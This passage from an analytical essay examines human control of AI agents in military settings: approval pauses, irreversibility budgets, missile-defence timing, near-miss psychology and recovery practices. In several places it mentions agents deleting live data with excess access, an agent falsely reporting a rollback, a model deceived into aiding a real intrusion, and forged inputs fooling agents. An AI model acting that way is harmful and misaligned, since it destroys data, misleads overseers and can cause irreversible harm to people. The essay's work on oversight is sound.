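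The duty to cancel an attack matters only while somebody can still stop it. A pilot can comply until the bomb leaves the aircraft, and an operator who can steer a missile in flight has a little longer. Somebody also has to notice the problem, because the duty applies only once it "becomes apparent." The operators in the Kabul drone strike missed a child who was visible on their video.

Agents could make the duty easier to meet. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might automatically check targets against public sources such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. An agent could repeat the check until the crew could no longer abort. But an agent could also make compliance harder, for example by leaving a report that contradicted the target list out of its summary.

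The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, applies a similar idea to design. The 2023 version requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else to end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The directive also defines operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is close to the time condition for repair, but, as in Scharre's argument, ending an engagement only limits the number of wrong strikes.

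The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. It also excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not cover ECHOTRIBBLE. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds it unclear how the directive classifies agents that plan and take several steps.

The same article gives an example of how human approval can become outdated. A commander sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or who would be responsible if it hit something else. The commander's judgement was sound at first, but nobody checked whether it still applied. A rule about ending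 engagements would help here only if the swarm treated the scattered tanks as a reason to stop and request new approval.

The directive's wording may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. A week later US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgement. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but officials were still revising the directive later that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which cites The Washington Post.

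Draft international rules are moving in the same direction. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* reports that in early September US and Russian diplomats removed a requirement from a draft UN agreement that a person check certain targets identified by AI before a strike. The draft is not yet binding, but the deleted check would have come at the last point when an error in the target list could be corrected before it caused harm.

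Some US rules favour reversible force over permanent force, and give machines more freedom where their mistakes should be easier to undo. US policy defines non-lethal weapons as those designed to incapacitate people or equipment while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage, and describes their intended effects as reversible. The actual effects can still be permanent, since a rubber bullet can blind someone. Directive 3000.09 lets developers skip an extra review by senior officials for autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

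Military planners make the same distinction in space. The US Space Force's Counter Communications System jams satellite signals, and the service calls its effect reversible because the link works again when the jamming stops. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a missile test, creating thousands of pieces of debris that can hit any country's spacecraft. Jamming the wrong satellite is clearly a less serious mistake than destroying it, but messages may still arrive too late to be useful, and a rival may take the interruption for the start of an attack and respond before the link returns.

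International law also has a rule about reversibility for *countermeasures*, which are steps that would normally break an obligation to another state but are lawful as a response to that state's own violation. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a countermeasure should, as far as possible, let the state taking it resume its obligations afterwards, because its purpose is to make the other state comply, not to punish it. The International Court of Justice had reasoned from the same purpose in 1997 that a countermeasure must be reversible.

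Countermeasures may not involve force, so this rule does not govern strikes. It could matter when a government uses its own agent to respond to a hostile cyber operation. Blocking a server for a week would fit the rule fairly well, while wiping it might not. The commission's phrase "as far as possible" allows some leeway because not every effect can be reversed, but an agent that treats blocking and wiping as equivalent would ignore whether the effects are reversible.

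### A pause that ends in inaction

Burak Oktenli, who studies how commanders can control autonomous systems, argues in a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute that the Pentagon's policy states a requirement but provides no mechanism for meeting it. If a system acts by default and finishes before a person can step in, the commander is responsible for a decision that he never made. Oktenli proposes three features to prevent this:

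- **Permission from outside the model.** A separate mechanism, ideally anchored in hardware that the agent does not control, decides whether each action may go ahead. In 2025 a state-linked attacker persuaded a commercial model that a real intrusion was an authorised exercise. A similar trick would not work on a mechanism that doesn't read the model's inputs.
- **A bounded pause.** Before a high-stakes action, the system waits for a fixed period. If nobody authorises the action in that time, the system aborts it.
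- **Autonomy that depends on the target.** The agent may collect sensor data or change position on its own, but a person must authorise a strike that could cause irreversible harm, such as one near protected civilian infrastructure.

The pause changes what happens when an operator responds slowly. Suppose an operator needs 90 seconds to check a target and the agent can launch in five. If the agent launches unless somebody objects, the check ends 85 seconds too late. If it waits two minutes and then aborts unless she approves, she has 30 seconds to spare, and if she is busy elsewhere, the result is a missed opportunity instead of a wrong strike.

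Outside permission would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion if the mechanism had required a person's approval to delete live data. But a mechanism can only apply the rules people give it. It would have approved a strike on the school in Minab if it had checked the target against the database that listed the school as a military site.

Oktenli also warns that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, but his remedies deal with this less convincingly. Setting autonomy by target catches a step that touches something important. It may miss a sequence of steps that an agent is allowed to take on its own, such as moving a radar, redirecting a patrol and cancelling a supply run, that together leave a base exposed.

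He rejects slowing autonomous systems to human speed because an enemy who did not slow down would gain the advantage. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) partly disagree. They argue that commanders are valuable partly because they can adjust the pace, and that the commercial model of agents as "primary drivers" is unsuitable for military command. They also worry that opposing automated systems could react to each other faster than people can follow. The five-second trading halt in the flash crash gives their concern some support, but the exchange could impose it on all traders, whereas a commander can slow only his own side.

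### An irreversibility budget

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, starts from the problem that Oktenli's design handles least well, in which many small actions add up to something that nobody can undo. Sahoo's remedy is an *irreversibility budget*. Each action gets a score from 0, for something fully reversible such as reading a database, to 1, for something fully irreversible such as sending an authorisation to release a weapon. The system adds up the scores as the agent works:

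Total = score of action 1 + score of action 2 + … + score of the latest action

When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. It must also show its planned actions and their expected scores, so the operator can intervene earlier.

If each of an agent's minor steps scores 0.1 and the limit on the total is 5.0, the agent pauses after 50 steps. A reviewer might find nothing to object to in any single step, but at the pause she can ask where the whole series is leading. A rule applied to each action separately would never trigger that review.

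The budget works much less well for a single grave action. Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight surveillance drones, each with a limit of 5.0. The scenario involves no strikes, but the same limit would be dangerous for an armed agent. One lethal strike scores 1, so on the budget alone the agent could authorise five strikes before it had to pause.

Another part of the framework would stop it sooner. Sahoo combines six measures of human control, including the share of the budget that remains, and restricts the agent according to the lowest. Each strike uses 20% of the budget. If the other five measures stay high, people monitor the agent more closely after the first strike, and after the third, when 40% of the budget remains, the agent may take only reversible actions. The framework therefore permits three irreversible strikes and forbids a fourth.

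A lower limit does not solve this. The total in Sahoo's formula counts only actions the agent has already taken, so even with a limit of 0.5, the pause would come after the first strike. The software could instead add the next action's score to the total before allowing that action. With that change, a limit of 0.9 would stop every strike, but it would also interrupt the agent at its ninth minor step, so no single limit can both allow routine work and prevent one catastrophic action.

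A better design would probably combine the budget with a rule for individual actions. Any action with a score above, say, 0.5 would need a person's approval however much of the budget remained, and the budget would cover the rest. Waghmare and Sufi's policy already contains such a rule for R4 actions.

The scores are also uncertain. In the scenario, the budget falls by about 0.85 units between the 23rd and 28th minutes, while a drone repositions itself and transmits data. A lethal strike would use only slightly more. The figures are illustrative and Sahoo says the measures need calibration, but adding up scores always treats some number of small effects as equal to a death. The scale also ends at 1 and measures reversibility, not severity, so a strike on an empty truck gets the same score as a strike on a full hospital. Sahoo would, however, take the number of people or things affected into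 account when setting scores.

Nobody has published a field test of the budget. An enemy could exploit it by feeding the system misleading data until its own safeguards restrict it, which Sahoo calls *denial of governance*. A cheap decoy that makes a drone move repeatedly could use up the drone's budget. The commander would then have to choose between renewing the budget without much thought and losing the drone's help during an attack.

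### When waiting is also irreversible

Both designs assume that an agent does no harm by stopping. The most serious objection to them is that this is false for a ship under missile attack. Being hit after waiting too long is as irreversible as shooting down an airliner by firing too soon.

Forces have both fired at the wrong target and failed to fire at a real threat. In May 1987, about a year before Vincennes shot down an airliner, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at another US warship, the frigate Stark. Its crew had tracked the aircraft but did not fire, and 37 sailors died. In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile because a timing error had built up in its software over about 100 hours of operation. The Scud killed 28 US soldiers in a barracks. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

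A simple calculation shows how much the objection matters. Let *q* be the chance that an approaching aircraft is about to attack. If the crew counts only expected deaths, it should fire when

*q* > deaths from a mistaken shot / (deaths from a mistaken shot + deaths from a missed attack)

If a missed attack kills 37 people, as on the Stark, and a mistaken shot would kill the 290 people on an airliner, the crew should be at least 89% sure of an attack before it fires. If the aircraft can only be a jet with a crew of two, 5% certainty is enough. The calculation assumes that every attack succeeds and every shot hits, and no law of war lets a commander decide simply by adding up lives. But it suggests that an agent that always defaults to inaction would get many defensive decisions wrong, and that the most valuable thing the crew can learn is what kind of aircraft it might be.

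One reply is to exempt missile defence from the rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but would exempt time-critical defensive systems. It argues that people can build almost no awareness of a situation in under three seconds and gain little more after about seven. Part of its evidence is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who are not a close match for air defence crews.

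Under a narrower exemption in Directive 3000.09, operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden attacks do not need the extra senior review if they target equipment and not people. This seems reasonable, because a missile has nobody aboard. But like the Army's manual-mode rule for Patriot, it does not protect a crewed aircraft that the software mistakes for a missile.

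A more promising reply is to tie the length of the pause to the threat. Suppose a missile will hit a ship in 60 seconds and an interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach it. The crew can wait up to 35 seconds and still fire in time, but waiting any longer is irreversible. A fixed pause of a minute would be too long to save the ship, and a fixed pause of five seconds would leave 30 seconds of possible checking unused. An agent could calculate the last safe moment to fire, show it to the crew and keep looking for evidence until then.

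The crew can also use those 35 seconds to take reversible steps, such as calling the aircraft on another frequency, turning the ship, preparing a launcher that cannot fire without a further command or launching decoys. Jamming may be reversible too, though it could disrupt friendly equipment. These steps improve the ship's chances in either case, and none of them kills the passengers if the aircraft turns out to be an airliner. Bomber crews took a similar reversible step when they started their engines during the false alarms of 1980.

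Somebody still has to choose what happens if no person has decided by the last safe moment. For missile defence, a commander might authorise the system in advance to fire at certain kinds of threat, in a defined area, for a limited time. The commander then has more time to decide but less information. Like the order to attack the tank formation, the authorisation can become outdated, for example if a friendly aircraft returns by an unexpected route. A short expiry time reduces this risk but does not remove it.

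The objection also applies to fewer tasks than it seems to. Defenders must respond to an incoming missile before it hits, but in many military tasks the deadline comes from the attacker's own plan. A school building in Minab posed no threat of attack, and the US would have lost some surprise at most by spending a day checking the target list. Delaying an attack can still let a mobile launcher move or a commander escape. But those losses are usually uncertain and the attacker can often try again, while a strike on the wrong building is irreversible.

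The Pentagon has told officials who approve counter-drone equipment to treat delay as an operational risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If an official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the defence secretary's office, so the request is escalated rather than automatically approved or refused. An agent planning a supply route could also escalate unanswered requests, because it has hours to find another person, but the crew with 35 seconds would need to have that person already on the line.

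## Which civilian lessons carry over to military use

The PocketOS agent deleted a database because it guessed, and the company got its data back because Railway happened to keep another copy. An agent in a military system could make almost the same guess, but a backup might not exist or might not help.

A planner can therefore split a civilian incident into cause, consequence and repair, and check each against the military task. In the formula for expected loss, the cause affects the chance of an error (*p*), the consequence determines the unrepaired loss (*L*), and the repair determines *r* and *s*.

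### One mistake in three settings

The PocketOS deletion required a token with too much access as well as the guess, and the Replit agent also gave a false report about the rollback. None of these problems depends on the companies' line of business.

Suppose an air defence headquarters keeps a list of the corridors that friendly aircraft use to return to base. For an exercise, the staff make a second list of invented corridors. Afterwards, an officer asks an agent to clear the exercise list. The agent finds two lists with similar names, guesses wrong and empties the live one, using an account that should only have been able to read it. It then reports that it has cleared the exercise list.

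People have mistaken tests for real events even when no AI agents were involved, as in NORAD's 1979 false alarm and Hawaii's missile alert. An agent that cleans up after exercises would have new opportunities to make this kind of mistake.

| When the live list disappears | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, and crews may not fire without an order | Some confusion among controllers | Staff restore last night's copy |
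| Wartime, with no aircraft due back for an hour | Crews lose a safeguard that they do not need yet | Staff restore the copy, if they notice within the hour |
| Wartime, with two jets five minutes away | Crews may treat the jets as hostile and fire | Staff restore the copy, but not the jets or their crews |

The staff can recover the list exactly in all three settings, so a record of data recovery alone would show three successes. But backups don't protect people from decisions that others made while the list was wrong.

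The causes of mistaken deletions are worth studying because testers can reproduce them without weapons or real aircraft. They could give a military agent two lists with similar names and an account with too much access, then see whether it checks before deleting. Civilian error rates are much harder to apply to military use because they depend on details such as how the lists are named and how the officer words the request.

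### People relax after a near miss

A planner who reads about PocketOS already knows that the story ended fairly well, and experiments suggest that this knowledge will influence her judgement.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure or a near miss, in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, while their ratings of the manager whose mission failed differed significantly. Managers got credit for luck, which Dillon and Tinsley regard as a missed chance to learn.

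In a second set of studies, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the same danger felt less serious to these people, even if they had not lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. A lower estimate could have been a sensible reason to take more risk, since someone who sees a bridge survive a storm has some reason to think it stronger than before.

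*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) extended the work to natural disasters. Its two parts, on flood insurance and hurricane evacuation, both included members of the public and professional risk experts. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), people who had experienced a near miss bought less insurance, sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate. The experts made the same mistake, so a planner's training may not prevent it.

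The effect depends on how people understand the near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people took fewer precautions against a hurricane if they had heard about an earlier near miss that did no harm, but not if they had heard about one with obvious bad consequences. The harmless version made people more optimistic in general, which accounted for their choices. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the two kinds "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, and people can think of the same event as either a disaster they avoided or one that almost happened.

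### Replications and contrary results

The group has found the hurricane result in more than one of its own experiments, but participants in these experiments said what they would do in imagined situations. Other researchers have found weaker effects, and some have found the opposite.

*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) pooled seven experiments in which 841 students played a simple computer game. In each of 400 rounds, a player chose a house in one of three villages and earned points. One village was safe. In another, a disaster struck about once in 100 rounds and hit 90% of the houses. In the third, disasters struck ten times as often but hit only 9% of the houses. The risk to any one house was therefore 0.9% per round in both dangerous villages.

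After a near miss, in which a disaster hit neighbouring houses but not the player's own, players became slightly more careful. The share who moved house rose by 14 percentage points in the village with rare, large disasters and by 8 points in the one with frequent, small disasters. After a direct hit, the share rose by 53 and 45 points respectively. A disaster in a different village made no clear difference.

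This contradicts the simple claim that near misses make people complacent, though the two sets of results are probably compatible. The players saw their neighbours' ruined houses on the screen, which makes the game closer to Dillon's "vulnerable" near misses. They also knew the exact odds, which planners almost never do. Moving to another house in the same dangerous village counted as a reaction, even though it did not reduce the player's risk.

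After their first direct hit in the game, 52% of players left the village with rare, large disasters, but only 28% left the equally risky village with frequent, small ones. If people treat agents the same way, they will tolerate a long series of minor errors that together do as much damage as one disaster that would have made them stop using the agent.

A real storm had a smaller effect than the imagined ones. In late August 2019, as Hurricane Dorian headed for Florida, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 871 residents by telephone over five days (*Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, 2023). The hurricane never made landfall in the state. Several months later, they questioned 255 of the same households again. Average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, but concern about the consequences and estimates of the chance of a flood and of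 the damage had not changed significantly.

This fits the idea that a near miss changes how a danger feels more than how likely people think it is. But the residents may have worried less simply because the hurricane threat had passed, and the survey had no comparison group. It also measured opinions, not whether anyone cancelled their insurance.

Dillon cites a 1998 paper by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on South Carolina, where many people evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, but the storm struck North Carolina instead. The unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached soon afterwards. *The Effects of Past Hurricane Experiences on Evacuation Intentions* (Demuth, Morss and colleagues, 2016) found that past experience makes people more willing to evacuate in some ways and less willing in others.

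The evidence suggests that a harmless outcome sometimes makes people careless, especially if nothing reminds them of the harm they escaped.

### What a repaired error should tell a planner

Whether these experiments apply to repaired agent errors depends partly on what counts as a near miss. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) limit the term to good outcomes that depended on chance, which excludes crises averted by last-minute heroic efforts. A company that restores its data from a backup it tests every night has not been lucky, and it can reasonably feel safer after the recovery. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club are closer to the experiments, since Crane did not know that Railway's copy existed and Grigorev's account didn't show the snapshot that saved his data.

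A repaired error also shows that the agent made a mistake and that the repair worked. The successful repair is encouraging, but only the evidence of the mistake carries over to a commander whose task allows no repair.

A rather poor backup system could still succeed at ten repairs in a row. If repairs failed one time in four, all ten would succeed about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

### Judging errors by what they would have cost

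One view is that being able to reverse an error hides how dangerous it was, so people should judge a civilian incident by the harm it would have done if nobody had repaired it. Dillon and Tinsley come close to this view when they complain that organisations don't hold managers to account for near misses, although they were writing about people, not software. Tinsley has since argued that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters, and that even organisations with competent leaders often fail to learn from them for basic psychological reasons.

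This rule changes the ranking of the well-known cases. By actual outcome, Gupta's overwritten files look worse than the DataTalks.Club deletion, because he recovered nothing and Grigorev apparently recovered nearly everything. Without repair, Gupta's loss would have been the same minor one, while DataTalks.Club would have permanently lost the records of all its older courses.

People may take risks because they have backups. An owner who knew she had no backup might never have let an agent near the database, so an estimate that removes the backup and changes nothing else will exaggerate the danger of civilian agents. The same estimate is about right for a military user who copies the civilian arrangement, including the broad access, into a task with no backup.

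The more serious weakness is that estimating the harm an error would have done without repair still measures only civilian harm. The estimate shows how bad losing a booking system would have been, but not how bad the same guess would be in a headquarters. It is most useful for choosing which incidents to investigate. Tang and colleagues found more than 16,000 episodes of friction in coding sessions, and no organisation could examine each one as if it had been a disaster.

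Organisations have some control over whether they notice near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes business professor Peter Madsen's study of in-flight anomalies from two decades of NASA's unmanned missions. Staff were more likely to report near misses when managers put safety ahead of other goals and stressed the importance of the project. A military unit that praises an agent's speed and never asks staff what they had to correct will probably collect few useful records.

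### A difference of degree

Another view is that civilian and military errors differ only in degree, because staff can correct many military mistakes, while some civilian ones are permanent. Waghmare and Sufi's scale suggests this too, since civilian and military errors appear in every class. People who want government agencies to adopt civilian recovery methods have to assume something similar.

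The clearest example is Nextgov's *When AI agents go rogue, the federal government needs reversible resilience* (2025). Its author is the public-sector technology chief of Rubrik, which sells data recovery products, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He expects agents to make mistakes in government and wants agencies to be able to undo them quickly. His recommendations are fairly specific:

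- Record every action an agent takes, along with the instructions behind it, so that staff can trace a change to its origin.
- Reverse individual changes to files, databases or settings without restoring the whole system.
- Require approval in stages for sensitive operations.
- Practise rollbacks regularly, and aim to limit the damage and restore trust within minutes.

Reversing individual changes would address a problem that Waghmare and Sufi measured, in which restoring an old copy erased other people's later work. Regular practice might have saved Grigorev much worry. But everything on the list concerns data that the agency holds, and the article offers no way to undo a message that a foreign government has read.

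The article also says that agencies should not use a system for sensitive government work if they cannot audit, explain and reverse it. Taken literally, this would rule out using agents for strikes, most releases of information and many cyber operations. The rule may be sensible, but it is much stricter than the article's confident tone suggests.

Most military errors differ from civilian ones only in degree, but losses are not spread evenly across them. Suppose a military's agents make 1,000 errors in a year, 990 in paperwork and supply and 10 in strikes. Each paperwork or supply error causes 1 unit of loss if nobody repairs it, and staff repair 90% of them completely. Each wrong strike causes 1,000 units of loss, and nobody can repair any of it. The paperwork and supply errors then cause 99 units of loss in total, and the strikes cause 10,000. In this invented example, wrong strikes make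 up 1% of the errors and 99% of the loss.

It therefore makes sense to apply this view to individual tasks rather than whole institutions. An agent that drafts supply orders in a peacetime headquarters has more in common with one at a wholesaler than with one that recommends targets, so civilian experience is a reasonable guide to it. By the same reasoning, a hospital or a chemical plant should be wary of lessons from coding assistants.

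### An adversary changes the recovery time

A third group of writers gives more weight to an enemy's attempts to cause errors, which recovery tools do not address. Oktenli, in his Modern War Institute article, argues that a model's own restraint is unreliable in war because an adversary who can shape its inputs can often shape what it treats as permitted. His example is the 2025 intrusion, in which a deceived model did most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations and people made decisions at only a handful of points. He also warns that if a machine acts quickly and a person reviews its actions slowly, the enemy can plan around the review.

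In a Brookings commentary on the Patriot shootdowns, the journalist Kelsey Atherton quotes Arthur Holland Michel, of the UN's disarmament research institute, who says that conditions in a war always vary more than the data developers used to build and check a system. An agent's civilian error rate is therefore a poor forecast of its error rate in war, even if the enemy does nothing to mislead it. An enemy can make the forecast worse by looking for inputs that the agent handles badly and supplying more of them.

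An adversary also affects the time condition, which requires a repair to finish before the harm occurs. Suppose a supply agent sends fuel to the wrong depot. The staff need 20 minutes to notice, 10 to decide and 30 to redirect the trucks, so the recovery time is one hour. The units that need the fuel will run short after eight hours.

| Situation | Recovery time | Time to harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
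| No enemy action | 1 hour | 8 hours, when units run short | Repaired in time |
| Enemy jams communications | 3 hours 10 minutes | 8 hours | Repaired in time |
| Enemy drone finds the unguarded fuel | 1 hour | 1 hour 30 minutes, when a strike arrives | Repaired in time |
| Both | 3 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | Fuel destroyed |

With the jamming, the staff take two hours to notice the mistake and an hour to redirect the trucks. They could cope with either problem alone, but an enemy who causes both turns a correctable mistake into a permanent loss. Testing the two problems separately would not reveal this.

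Errors caused by an enemy are also more likely to happen together. If ten units each use a copy of the same agent, and each copy independently has a 1% chance of misrouting its unit's fuel on a given day, the chance that three or more do so on the same day is about 0.01%. A single forged message that fools the model could make all ten misroute fuel within minutes. A team that needs half an hour to correct each error would take five hours to correct all ten.

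An enemy can also attack the recovery process. It might destroy the backups first, or fake an intrusion so that staff restore an old copy of their data and lose their newest reports.

This argument is strong about what could happen, but the accident record supports it less. Iranian gunboats were firing on Vincennes, which put the crew under pressure, but Iran did not trick them into misreading the airliner's altitude. No enemy caused the Patriot crews' mistakes about friendly aircraft, the Gettysburg shootdown or the outdated record of the school in Minab. In these cases the enemy mattered mostly because people expected an attack and hurried. However, a paragraph of text can sometimes make a language model abandon its instructions, which was not true of the people and machines in these accidents.

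Civilian systems also face deliberate attacks, as the case of the thirty organisations shows. Criminals probe a bank's agent every day, so it may be better tested against deception than a military agent that has only worked on an isolated network. Military users can probably learn more from civilian cases of fraud and intrusion than from the well-known accidental deletions.

Fast recovery can also be more valuable when there is an adversary. Federal News Network's *The new cyber deterrent isn't a weapon, it's cyber recovery* (2026), a commentary, argues that AI agents don't fear punishment, so the Pentagon can't deter their attacks by threatening to retaliate against the agents. If the Pentagon can restore its data quickly, an enemy may doubt that a cyberattack would succeed and may decide against the missile strike planned to follow it. This is plausible for sabotage, where the enemy benefits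 only while the system is down. It doesn't work for theft, because restoring the original war plan doesn't reduce what an enemy gains from having copied it.

### Practices that transfer

Backups outside the agent's reach transfer well to any military task that consists mainly of data. They would have protected the list of air corridors just as they protected PocketOS. A ship that has to keep radio silence cannot phone its provider as Grigorev did, so it needs a copy on board that its own crew can restore. Each extra copy of secret material can also be stolen, so commanders may reasonably keep fewer copies of a list of informants than of a list of spare parts.

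Delayed deletion also transfers, and it suits militaries' lists of hospitals, schools and other places that forces must not attack particularly well. If an agent removes an entry, the protection could stay in force for 48 hours while a person reviews the change. New entries could take effect at once. Mistakes would then tend to leave a building protected for too long, which is usually less harmful than leaving it unprotected. The delay does not help if a building was never on the list, and it would be harmful where files must be deleted immediately and permanently, such as when a unit is about to lose its headquarters to the enemy.

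Early detection is probably the most widely useful lesson, because it helps even with errors that nobody can reverse. If a plan leaks, for example, commanders may still have time to change it. But assigning a person to watch the agent is a weak form of detection. The Brookings commentary cites John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's study of the Patriot shootdowns and found that people are very poor at monitoring an automatic system and stepping in when it fails. Automatic comparison with another source is more promising, as long as that source doesn't depend on the same data as the agent.

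The idea behind a staging environment, which is to let errors happen where they do little harm, also applies to some military systems. Larry Lewis, whose 2019 analysis of military AI is cited by Brookings, recommends "tactical patience". An uncrewed vehicle can move closer to a possible threat to identify it, even though the enemy may destroy the vehicle, because no crew will die. If it waits too long to fire, the military loses a machine it can replace, whereas a crewed vehicle that fires too early may kill people. The likely error is then one that costs money instead of one that nobody can compensate for. Tactical patience doesn't help if the machine is a barracks' only defense against a missile.

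### Release first and fix later

Releasing software early and correcting it as problems appear is the civilian habit that transfers worst to military use. Annett and Giordano object to the technology writer Yasmeen Ahmad's claim that success with agents depends on "high-velocity deployment". They think this approach fits badly with military operations because pressure for speed can displace the checks that a use of force requires.

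Fixing faults after release works in civilian software partly because of backups, but also because users who find a fault usually complain, as a Cursor customer did on Reddit, and the company can correct it within hours. An enemy who finds a fault in a military system has reason to keep quiet until exploiting it is most useful, so the developers may first learn of it from a single large failure.

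Militaries still have to fix software after they release it. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day too late, which surely shows that corrections should be sent faster. But militaries can avoid using live operations to find the faults. A headquarters could run a new agent alongside its staff for some months, without letting it send or change anything, and compare its proposals with the staff's decisions. Every disagreement would be worth examining, whether the agent or the staff turned out to be wrong.

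For tasks such as leave requests and maintenance schedules, this would be excessive, and an office could release an agent quickly and repair its mistakes as any company would. The risk is that people then cite the office's good record as a reason to give the same agent more serious work. If the agent handled 10,000 leave requests and staff quietly corrected 100 of them, that record depended on the staff's ability to correct its errors. Before the agent handles anything that staff cannot correct, somebody needs to find out what caused those 100 errors.
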